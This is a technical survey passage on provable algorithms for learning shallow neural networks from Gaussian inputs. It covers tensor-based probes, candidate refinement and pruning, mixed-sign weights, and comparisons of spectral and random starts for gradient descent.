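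Complex Gaussian probes, $u=a+ic$ with independent real Gaussian vectors $a$ and $c$, make the cost polynomial. The squared entries of a real Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions sum to about $d$. For a complex one, the sum is $\|a\|^2-\|c\|^2+2i\,a\cdot c$, which mostly cancels, leaving a typical size of $\sqrt d$. Applying a probe to the moment tensor can multiply sampling errors by this sum. In an example with two slots and $d=100$, with both kinds of probe scaled to give the same average signal, the real probe gives 34 times as much squared error. The gap widens with more slots.

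The algorithm compresses $p$ of the moment tensor's slots at a time to $k$ dimensions, using a chain of small computations like the one Diakonikolas and Kane introduced. It works with an array of size $k\times k\times d\times d$ and never writes out the tensor itself.

### Refining, testing and pruning

An overlap of 0.99 is far too low for accurate prediction, but making the probe step more accurate would again make its complexity more than polynomial. The algorithm instead repeats the coarse step on modified data in which small angles become large.

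Suppose a candidate $q$ lies 10 degrees from a neuron $w$. The learner keeps mostly examples with $q\cdot x$ close to zero, accepting each input with probability

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma^{-2}-1}{2}(q\cdot x)^2\Big)$$

for a small $\gamma$. It then stretches the accepted inputs along $q$ until they have variance 1 in that direction again. The result is a standard Gaussian input distribution, with labels from another positive ReLU teacher. In this new teacher each neuron points almost exactly along the part of $w_i$ orthogonal to $q$. The 10-degree difference has become nearly a right angle, and the coarse step can find its direction.

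Let $R$ be an upper bound on the angle between the candidate and the neuron. The algorithm turns the candidate by $\frac45R$ towards the direction it has just found, and also tries the opposite turn because the sign is unknown. It keeps the unturned candidate too, which is already within $\frac35R$ of the neuron if the true angle is at most $\frac35R$. If the true angle is between $\frac35R$ and $R$, the correct turn would leave an angle of at most $\frac15R$ if the direction were exact. The error in the direction adds at most $\frac25R$, so the turned candidate is within $\frac35R$ of the neuron. Each repetition therefore multiplies the bound by $\frac35$, and three repetitions reduce it to $0.216R$.

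Each repetition multiplies the number of candidates, so the algorithm has to discard most of them. For a candidate $q$ and a large even order $j$, it estimates

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[y\,He_j(q\cdot x)]}{m_j}=\sum_{i=1}^kv_i\,(q\cdot w_i)^j.$$

All the terms are non-negative, so they cannot cancel. The sum is relatively large if $q$ is close to a heavy neuron's line and much smaller if $q$ is far from every neuron's line. The algorithm drops candidates for which the sum is too small.

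The remaining candidates may include many near-copies. The algorithm goes through them in order and keeps one only if its angle to every candidate already kept is more than about twice the test radius. Two kept candidates cannot be close to the same neuron, so at most $k$ are kept. Replacing a dropped candidate with a nearby kept one roughly triples the bound on the angle, so a full round reduces $R$ to about $0.65R$. For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, 15 rounds bring every heavy neuron's line within 0.14 degrees of a candidate.

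The last step fits the predictor. If $q_1,\dots,q_m$ are the final candidates, the learner minimises the average of

$$\Big(y-\hat M_1\cdot x-\frac12\sum_{j=1}^m\alpha_j\,|q_j\cdot x|\Big)^2$$

over coefficients $\alpha_j\ge0$ whose sum is at most $k$. This is a convex problem. The candidates may be nearly parallel, which makes the individual coefficients unreliable, but the prediction error stays small because many different coefficients predict equally well.

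This algorithm is impractical even though its complexity is polynomial. For the same $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the constants in the proof require moments of order about 9,500, and each refinement step accepts one example in 74 million. The stated bound for the test alone grows as $(k/b)^{810}$, where $k/b=4{,}000$. Diakonikolas and colleagues chose the constants for convenience, so much smaller ones are probably possible. The theorem rules out an exponential barrier for positive sums, but it doesn't give a usable sample size.

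### What the learner gets back

The algorithm returns an accurate predictor and a list of at most $k$ directions. Every heavy neuron is close to one of these directions, up to sign, but a light neuron may not be close to any. One direction can represent several neurons, and its coefficient in the predictor is then roughly the sum of their output weights.

Zheng states a similar guarantee for the directions separately, for any accuracy $R$ and any cut-off for the output weights, at a cost polynomial in the reciprocals of both. This can recover individual neurons without a bound on $\kappa$. If all $k$ neurons are heavy and their lines are more than $2R$ apart, no direction in the list can be within $R$ of two of them, so the list must match the neurons one to one. For two neurons 10 degrees apart, any $R$ below 5 degrees works.

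Separation in this sense is a weaker requirement than good conditioning. The three neurons at 120 degrees have infinite $\kappa$, but their lines are 60 degrees apart, and the learner can find all three lines, though not the neurons' signs, which the labels do not determine.

### Noisy labels and teachers that do not quite fit

Zheng's algorithm, also from October 2026, follows the same overall plan but finds the coarse directions differently. It fills the slots of the moment tensor one at a time, drawing each random vector from a distribution that depends on the result so far. Each draw shifts the balance further towards one cluster of neurons. If the output weights add up to at most 1, a single run returns a direction close to a given heavy neuron with probability at least a third of that neuron's output weight, so the learner doesn't have to keep drawing probes until one happens to work.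 The refinement is also faster, with each round reducing the angle bound by a factor of about 110.

Both algorithms tolerate label noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues allow noise that is independent of the input, with polynomial overhead. Zheng requires only that the noise have mean zero at every input and finite variance $\sigma^2$ overall, so the noise can be much larger for some inputs than for others. The number of examples Zheng's algorithm needs grows in proportion to $1+\sigma^2$.

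Zheng's predictor is a ReLU network with positive output weights. The fit uses ReLUs along both $q_j$ and $-q_j$ for each direction $q_j$, with weights $c_j^+$ and $c_j^-$. The sum $c_j^++c_j^-$ fixes the coefficient of $|q_j\cdot x|$, while the differences affect the predictor only through the vector $\sum_j(c_j^+-c_j^-)q_j$. While the directions with two non-zero weights are linearly dependent, the learner can change their differences without changing this vector, until one of the weights reaches zero. The process stops when these directions are linearly independent, so at most $\min\{k,d\}$ pairs still have two non-zero weights, which gives the width of $k+\min\{k,d\}$ mentioned in the first section.

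Zheng also covers teachers that are not exactly positive ReLU sums. Let $A$ be the smallest mean squared difference between the average label at each input and any network of the assumed form with $k$ neurons. The predictor's mean squared error is then at most

$$\sigma^2+C\,k^3\log^{9/2}(2k/\varepsilon)\,A+\varepsilon.$$

The unavoidable noise enters with a coefficient of exactly 1, which is the best possible, but the coefficient of the misfit $A$ is very large. For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ it is about 9 million times the constant $C$. These networks have a mean squared output of at most 1/2, so if $C=1$ the bound is informative only when $A$ is below about $5\times10^{-8}$. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the teacher is almost exactly of the right form.

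### Output weights of mixed sign

All these arguments require positive output weights. If two nearly parallel neurons have output weights of opposite sign, their contributions to the probed matrix nearly cancel, so a cluster no longer behaves like one strong neuron. The test for candidates fails for the same reason.

Chen and Narayanan (2023), in *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks*, handle mixed signs with $(dkB/\varepsilon)^{O(k^2)}$ examples and a similar running time, where $B\ge1$ bounds the sum of the absolute output weights. They insert one random probe $u$ into moments of every even order up to $2k^2+2$. Each order weights neuron $i$ by a different power of $t_i=(w_i\cdot u)^2$, so linear combinations of the matrices give

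$$\sum_{i=1}^kv_i\,P(t_i)\,w_iw_i^\top$$

for any polynomial $P$ of degree up to $k^2$. A suitable $P$ equals 1 on one cluster and 0 on all other neurons.

For example, suppose two close neurons have $t=0.10$ and $t=0.12$, and a third has $t=0.50$. The polynomial

$$P(t)=1-\frac{(t-0.10)(t-0.12)}{(0.50-0.10)(0.50-0.12)}$$

isolates the first two. Its denominators contain only the gaps between the cluster and the third neuron, so its coefficients stay moderate however close the first two are to each other. The algorithm doesn't need to know $P$. Its existence shows that the leading eigenvectors of the matrices together span a space that comes close to every cluster that matters for prediction. The learner finds an approximation to this space with $O(k)$ dimensions and searches it exhaustively.

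An earlier algorithm by Chen, Dou and colleagues recovered a few neurons at a time and subtracted them. Errors grew exponentially in $k$ at each stage, and after about $\log k$ stages the exponent was larger than any fixed power of $k$. Chen and Narayanan show that the first stage already contains all the information the learner needs. Diakonikolas and Kane then lowered the exponent from $O(k^2)$ to $O(k)$ in 2024.

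This is close to the best possible for correlational methods, which use the raw label only through averages. Chen and Narayanan explain that any such method needs at least $d^{\Omega(k)}$ time to reach even a constant error. This bound covers noisy gradient descent on the squared loss. The positive-sum algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues is also correlational, so it cannot extend directly to mixed signs.

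Suppose a teacher has eight ReLU neurons whose unit weight vectors are spaced 45 degrees apart in a plane, with output weights that alternate between $+1$ and $-1$. The moments of orders 1, 2 and 3 cancel, so a correlational method must use order 4 and needs about $d^2$ examples. With $2m$ neurons arranged in the same way, evenly spaced and with $m$ even, the first informative order is $m$. The power of $d$ in the number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

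Transforming the labels removes this growth. For the eight-neuron teacher, the average of $y^2(xx^\top-I)$ equals $\mathbb{E}[y^2]$ times the projector onto the plane, and order $d$ examples are enough to find the plane. This agrees with the previous section's result that ReLU networks have a generative leap of at most 2. Chen, Klivans and Meka had already given an algorithm for ReLU networks of any depth without biases. Its running time is polynomial in $d$, with a power that does not depend on $k$, but exponential in the size of the network and in $1/\varepsilon$.

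No one knows whether any algorithm for mixed-sign networks can be polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$ at once. Diakonikolas and colleagues listed this question as open for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks without biases in October 2026. If the neurons have biases and the labels contain a little Gaussian noise, a 2024 result rules out such an algorithm under a cryptographic assumption. The obstacle is specific to random examples, because an algorithm that can choose its inputs and get their exact labels can learn mixed-sign networks in polynomial time, even with biases.

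## Whether gradient descent needs a spectral start

The convergence theorem of Zhong and colleagues covers only starting points inside the basin, so it shows that a good spectral start is enough but leaves open whether gradient descent needs one. Other groups have since proved that gradient descent can find a teacher's direction or its signal subspace from a random start, though often with a modified loss, activation or network width.

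### Experiments that favour a spectral start

Zhong and colleagues compared three starting points for a squared-ReLU teacher with $d=10$, $k=5$, $\kappa=2$ and 10,000 examples. In the first run, the tensor method set the initial weights of both layers, and gradient descent then trained only the hidden weights. In the second, both layers started from random Gaussian values and gradient descent trained both. In the third, the hidden weights started at random, but the output weights were fixed at their true values. The tensor start converged fastest. The fully random start did not converge, even with extra iterations. The third run converged, and did so exponentially once its loss was small.

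The third run weakens the case for a spectral start, because random hidden weights were good enough once the output weights were right. The fully random start may have failed because it had the wrong number of positive output weights. If the signs of the teacher's five output weights and the student's five are all random, the two networks have the same number of positive output weights with probability 252/1,024, or about 25%. Otherwise gradient descent has to move at least one output weight through zero. Trying all six possible numbers of positive output weights might have worked as well as a tensor decomposition.

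The setting is also too small to test the main argument for a spectral start, which concerns high dimensions. The projection of a random unit vector onto a five-dimensional signal subspace has length about 0.71 in 10 dimensions and about 0.022 in 10,000.

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, made a more informative comparison of random and spectral starts, in dimensions from 1,000 to 4,000. The teacher was one squared neuron, and the student was one neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They trained with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, and counted a run as successful if the final overlap was at least 1/2. A random start needed about five times as many examples as the optimal spectral start. Their theory predicts a threshold of about 6.0 examples per dimension for the random start, 12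 times the threshold of 1/2 for weak recovery by the best spectral method.

Part of the fivefold gap comes from the starting point. The formula given earlier for the message-passing estimate gives a spectral estimate an overlap of 1/2 at 1.33 examples per dimension, before any gradient step. A run from the spectral start can therefore pass this test even if gradient descent improves the estimate only a little.

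Montanari and Wang split the signal subspace into easy and hard directions. Gradient descent starts to learn the easy ones within a fixed number of steps. A direction is hard if the input's coordinate along it averages zero, even given the label and the coordinates along the easy directions. If a teacher has $k$ neurons with equal output weights and orthogonal weight vectors of equal length, the sum of the weight vectors is easy and the other $k-1$ directions are hard. After any fixed number of steps, the student's overlap with the hard directions tends to zero as $d$ grows.

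To move along a hard direction, gradient descent needs negative curvature there. For a student with one neuron, the Hessian has the form

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n g(y_j,\hat w\cdot x_j)\,x_jx_j^\top,$$

which is a spectral matrix whose preprocessing function $g$ depends on the loss, the activation and the student's current prediction. This function is not the optimal one, which explains the higher threshold. Montanari and Wang prove when an eigenvector of the Hessian begins to overlap with the hard directions. They argue only heuristically that later training follows this eigenvector, but their simulations agree with the predicted threshold.

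### Power iteration inside gradient descent

If the Hessian near a random start is a spectral matrix, gradient descent can act as the power method. Zhang, Wang, Fu and Lee use this idea in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* to prove a recovery guarantee for the whole signal subspace.

Their student has many hidden neurons with very small random weights. Its neurons come in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights, so its output is zero at the start. The gradient for neuron $i$ is

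$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \ell'(\hat y_j,y_j)\,\hat v_i\,\phi'(\hat w_i\cdot x_j)\,x_j,$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the student's prediction and $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to it. While the weights are small, $\hat y_j$ is close to zero. The activation satisfies $\phi'(0)=0$ and $\phi''(0)=1$, so $\phi'(\hat w_i\cdot x_j)$ is close to $\hat w_i\cdot x_j$. The gradient is then approximately $\hat v_i D\hat w_i$, with

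$$D=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\ell'(0,y_j)\,x_jx_j^\top.$$

With a suitable amount of weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, the old weight vector cancels and the new one is proportional to $D\hat w_i$. This is one step of the power method with preprocessing function $\ell'(0,y)$. Up to sign, that function is the raw label for the squared loss and a capped label for the Huber loss.

The number of steps $T$ has to be neither too small nor too large. Every step shrinks the noise relative to the signal, but it also strengthens the largest signal eigenvalue relative to the smallest. After too many steps, all neurons point along one direction and the others are lost. If $\chi$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest signal eigenvalue (in absolute value), the theorem requires, up to a constant,

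$$n\ge d^{1+1/T}\chi^2+d\,T^2\chi^{2T}\log d.$$

The first term suppresses the noise, and the second preserves the weakest direction. The table gives both terms per dimension for $d=10{,}000$ and $\chi=2$, without the constant.

| Steps $T$ | Suppressing noise | Keeping the weakest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 37 |
| 2 | 400 | 590 |
| 3 | 86 | 5,300 |
| 4 | 40 | 38,000 |

Two steps are best here, but the best number of steps, $T$, grows as $\sqrt{\log d}$. With that choice of $T$, the number of examples needed is $d$ times a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of $d$ but faster than any power of $\log d$. The running time is $d^2$ times a similar factor, which is nearly optimal because reading $d$ examples of $d$ coordinates already takes $d^2$ operations.

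After these steps, the learner redraws the biases at random and fits the output weights on a second batch of examples, which is a convex problem. The final prediction error tends to zero as $d$ grows. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, and the noiseless label is a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number of directions. This excludes ReLU teachers.
- The student's activation is flat at zero and curves there, which excludes tanh and the sigmoid. Combinations of it must also approximate powers of $z$ well.
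- The loss is convex, and its first two derivatives are bounded. Some activations also allow the squared loss. The average of $\ell'(0,y)$ is zero.
- The average of $D$ has full rank on the signal subspace, so all directions must appear in the second moment at once. This excludes staircase functions, which reveal some directions only after others.
- The initial weights are tiny, and the two layers train separately.

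The required width is unrealistically large. For a degree-2 teacher with the $d$ and $\chi$ above, the formula gives about $10^{34}$ neurons even under its most favourable assumption about the activation. In the simulations, four neurons trained with the Adam optimiser were enough, and the sample size needed to reach a given test error grew closer to linearly in $d$ as $d$ increased.

The loss made a large difference in another simulation, where the label was a sum of two neurons with activation $He_4$. For this activation, the raw label has no second moment, but a function of it does. The student found neither direction with the squared loss, even at 80 examples per dimension, whereas with the Huber loss its best overlap rose from near 0 to near 1 at about 20 examples per dimension.

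The need to stop early may come from training only the first layer. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes how, when the information exponent is 2, gradient descent on a two-layer network with small initial weights moves from one saddle point of the loss to the next, learning the leading directions of the label-weighted second moment in turn. Such a network would not have to stop training before the strongest direction takes over.

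### Using each example once or many times

One-pass training, or online gradient descent, is easier to analyse because the example used at each step is independent of the current weights. But for even activations such as $z^2$, it needs an extra factor of $\log d$ in the number of examples. The overlap starts near $1/\sqrt d$ and grows exponentially, so it takes time proportional to $\log d$ to reach a constant. With steps of order $1/d$, the largest size for which the standard analysis works, each unit of time uses about $d$ fresh examples, so the total is of order $d\log d$.

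Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, asked whether reusing the whole dataset at every step removes the logarithm. They first considered a squared neuron trained on the correlation loss, which is the average of $-y\,\phi(\hat w\cdot x)$ over the examples, with $\hat w$ kept at length 1. In this setting, full-batch gradient flow is a continuous power method on the matrix $\frac2n\sum_j y_jx_jx_j^\top$. They proved that the overlap with the teacher tends to zero if $n$ grows more slowly than $d\log d$, so reusing the data does not remove the logarithm in this case.

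The obstacle is the largest label, which is about $2\log n$. Leaving out the factor 2 in front of the matrix, the example with that label contributes an eigenvalue of about $2d\log n/n$, while the signal eigenvalue is 3. The signal eigenvalue is larger only if $n/d$ exceeds $\frac23\log n$, which is about 7.5 at $d=10{,}000$ and 11 at $d=1{,}000{,}000$.

Capping the activation removes the obstacle. If both teacher and student use $z^2$ with a smooth cut-off at a large constant $M$, full-batch gradient flow achieves weak recovery with order $d$ examples. One-pass training under the same limit on the step size still needs $d\log d$ for this activation. The improvement therefore depends on both reusing the data and bounding the labels.

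For the squared loss with a similar cap, Kovačević and colleagues also prove exact recovery from a very small random start. The student gets near the teacher in a search phase of order $\log d$ steps, and the error then shrinks exponentially. The theorem requires at least a constant times $M^4$ examples per dimension. At $M=8$, $M^4$ is 4,096, but the simulations with this cap used only 10 examples per dimension.

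For other activations, reusing data can reduce the number of samples needed by more than a logarithmic factor. After a gradient step on an example, the student's output on that example depends on its label. A second step on the same example therefore involves a nonlinear function of the label, which acts as preprocessing. According to Kovačević and colleagues, earlier work showed that using each example twice can lower the information exponent in this way. Data reuse cannot remove the logarithmic factor for even activations, because no function of their labels has an information exponent below 2.

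### Wider students

A student with more neurons than the teacher can also get more information from the curvature at a random start. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, studied a teacher that averages $k$ squared neurons and a student that averages $K$ of them. Each example's loss is

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2(a+y)},$$

where the constant $a>0$ controls how much the loss discounts large labels. They calculated the number of examples per dimension at which the Hessian at a random start has an outlier eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the teacher.

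As $K$ grows, this threshold approaches $k(a+1)/2$. For one teacher neuron, the limit is 1 at $a=1$ and 0.55 at $a=0.1$. As $a$ approaches zero, the limit falls to $k/2$, the weak-recovery threshold of the best spectral method.

The agreement comes from how the Hessian weights the examples. A very wide random student averages so many squared neurons that it predicts almost exactly 1 for every input. Nearly all of the Hessian then weights each example in proportion to $(1-y)/(a+y)$. At $a=0$ this becomes $1/y-1$, the negative of the optimal preprocessing function for a squared neuron. The sign does not matter because the Hessian's informative eigenvalue is the smallest, not the largest. A narrow student's predictions vary randomly between examples, which adds noise to these weights.

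Adding neurons usually lowers the threshold. With enough of them, the overlap jumps from zero to a positive value at the threshold instead of growing gradually, and near the width where this change occurs, extra neurons can raise the threshold slightly. This effect is weaker in finite dimensions. When the overlap jumps, there are so few eigenvalues near the edge of the bulk that the smallest noise eigenvalue usually lies well inside the bulk, at a distance of order $1/\log d$ from the edge. The informative eigenvalue therefore stands out at a lower sampling ratio than the theory for infinite $d$ predicts.

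These results describe the curvature at the starting point, and Annesi and colleagues did not run gradient descent. An informative direction at the start helps only if training follows it before the weights move elsewhere. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, studied training for student networks with at least $d$ neurons with quadratic activations.

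A student with at least as many hidden neurons as input dimensions can represent any positive semidefinite matrix $\hat W\hat W^\top$, and the loss is convex in this matrix. Gradient flow then provably reaches zero training loss from a random start, but it is guaranteed to find the teacher only if no other positive semidefinite matrix fits the same labels. For a teacher with one neuron, another matrix almost always fits when there are fewer than two examples per dimension. Above two, there is a positive probability that the teacher is the only solution. A heuristic count puts the threshold at $k+1$ examples per dimension for a teacher with $k$ neurons, and simulations in small dimensions agree. Without the extra width, gradient descent needed about seven examples per dimension in simulations with one teacher neuron.

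The wide student needs less data but more computation. At $d=10{,}000$ it has at least $10^8$ weights, compared with 10,000 for a single neuron. If the teacher has fewer than $d$ neurons, the loss with unlimited data falls only as $1/t^2$ at late times $t$, because the redundant neurons shrink slowly. Reducing the loss a hundredfold therefore requires training for ten times as long. A student as narrow as the teacher converges exponentially once it is inside the basin.

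### Redesigning the loss

Another way to avoid bad local minima is to change the loss so that it has none. Ge and colleagues did this in 2017 for teachers with positive output weights. For orthogonal weight vectors of length 1, with as many neurons as dimensions, their loss with unlimited data is

$$c_1\sum_i v_i\sum_{j\ne l}(w_i\cdot\hat w_j)^2(w_i\cdot\hat w_l)^2-c_2\sum_{i,j}v_i(w_i\cdot\hat w_j)^4+c_3\sum_j(\|\hat w_j\|^2-1)^2,$$

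with positive constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. The first term penalises two student neurons that overlap with the same teacher neuron. The second rewards each student neuron for aligning with a single teacher neuron, and the third keeps its length near 1. The learner does not know the $w_i$, but it can estimate the first two terms by averaging the label times polynomials of degree 4 in the input.

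Each of the first two terms fixes a problem with the other. With the lengths held at 1, the first term alone can have bad local minima when the largest output weight is more than twice the smallest. If only the second were used, every student neuron could settle on the same teacher neuron. If $c_2$ is small enough and $c_3$ large enough, every local minimum matches the teacher up to the order of the neurons, their signs and a small change in length. Every saddle point has a direction of negative curvature, so stochastic gradient descent can escape it. A linear regression then recovers the output weights. Ge and colleagues extend the result to weight vectors that are linearly independent but not orthogonal.

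The method needs the activation's fourth Hermite coefficient to be non-zero, so it covers the ReLU but not the squared ReLU. Of these two activations, the full guarantee of Zhong and colleagues covers only the squared ReLU.

Learning with the new loss takes a large number of examples. The theorem guarantees only that some fixed polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. In simulations with 50 orthogonal ReLU neurons in 50 dimensions, the new loss recovered the teacher, but Ge and colleagues used 262,144 fresh examples for each gradient step to reduce noise. They plotted roughly 80,000 steps, which amounts to about $2\times10^{10}$ examples for a teacher with 2,500 hidden weights.

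Gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss, with batches of 256, did not find the teacher in any of five runs. It did find the teacher with batches of 8,192 when the student's ReLU was replaced with the second- and fourth-order terms of its Hermite expansion. Ge and colleagues conjecture that the squared loss for this modified student has no bad local minima under mild conditions, but they could not prove it.

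### When the spectral step still pays

A spectral step can save many passes over the data. In the search phase that Kovačević and colleagues analyse, with ample data, the matrix that drives gradient descent has a signal eigenvalue near 6 and other eigenvalues of at most about 2. One step of the power method therefore multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by at least about 3. In 10,000 dimensions, about four such steps raise the overlap from 0.01 to a constant. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the ratio by only $(1+6\eta)/(1+2\eta)$. At the step size of their simulations, 0.1/64, the same increase in overlap takes about 740 steps, and each takes about as much computation as a power step. Larger steps would narrow the gap, but the curvature near the teacher limits their size.

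The logarithm in the sample size is a weaker reason to use a spectral start, because capping the labels can remove it with or without one. Constant factors also matter about as much as the logarithm. At $d=10{,}000$, $\log d$ is 9.2, while the choice of start alone changed the required sample size fivefold in Montanari and Wang's experiment. A spectral start is most useful with only a few examples per dimension. With hundreds per dimension and a single neuron to find, a random start with a suitable loss should do nearly as well.

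The case for a spectral start is strongest when the student has the same width as the teacher and the learner wants the individual weights. Safran and Shamir found bad local minima in this setting even with orthogonal neurons and unlimited data. There is still little theory on how often random starts avoid them. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) notes that earlier work had not fully explained the training dynamics even for two ReLU neurons. The dynamics are difficult to analyze partly because the two-neuron target contains both an easy direction and one that appears only at second order.

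The implicit power iteration does not solve this problem, because it replaces only the matrix part of the spectral stage. It gives a student whose weights span the signal subspace, but the learner would still have to find the teacher's individual weight vectors within that subspace. The tensor step does this in $k$ dimensions, which takes little computation when the teacher is narrow. Gradient descent therefore has more trouble replacing the tensor step than any other part of the spectral stage.
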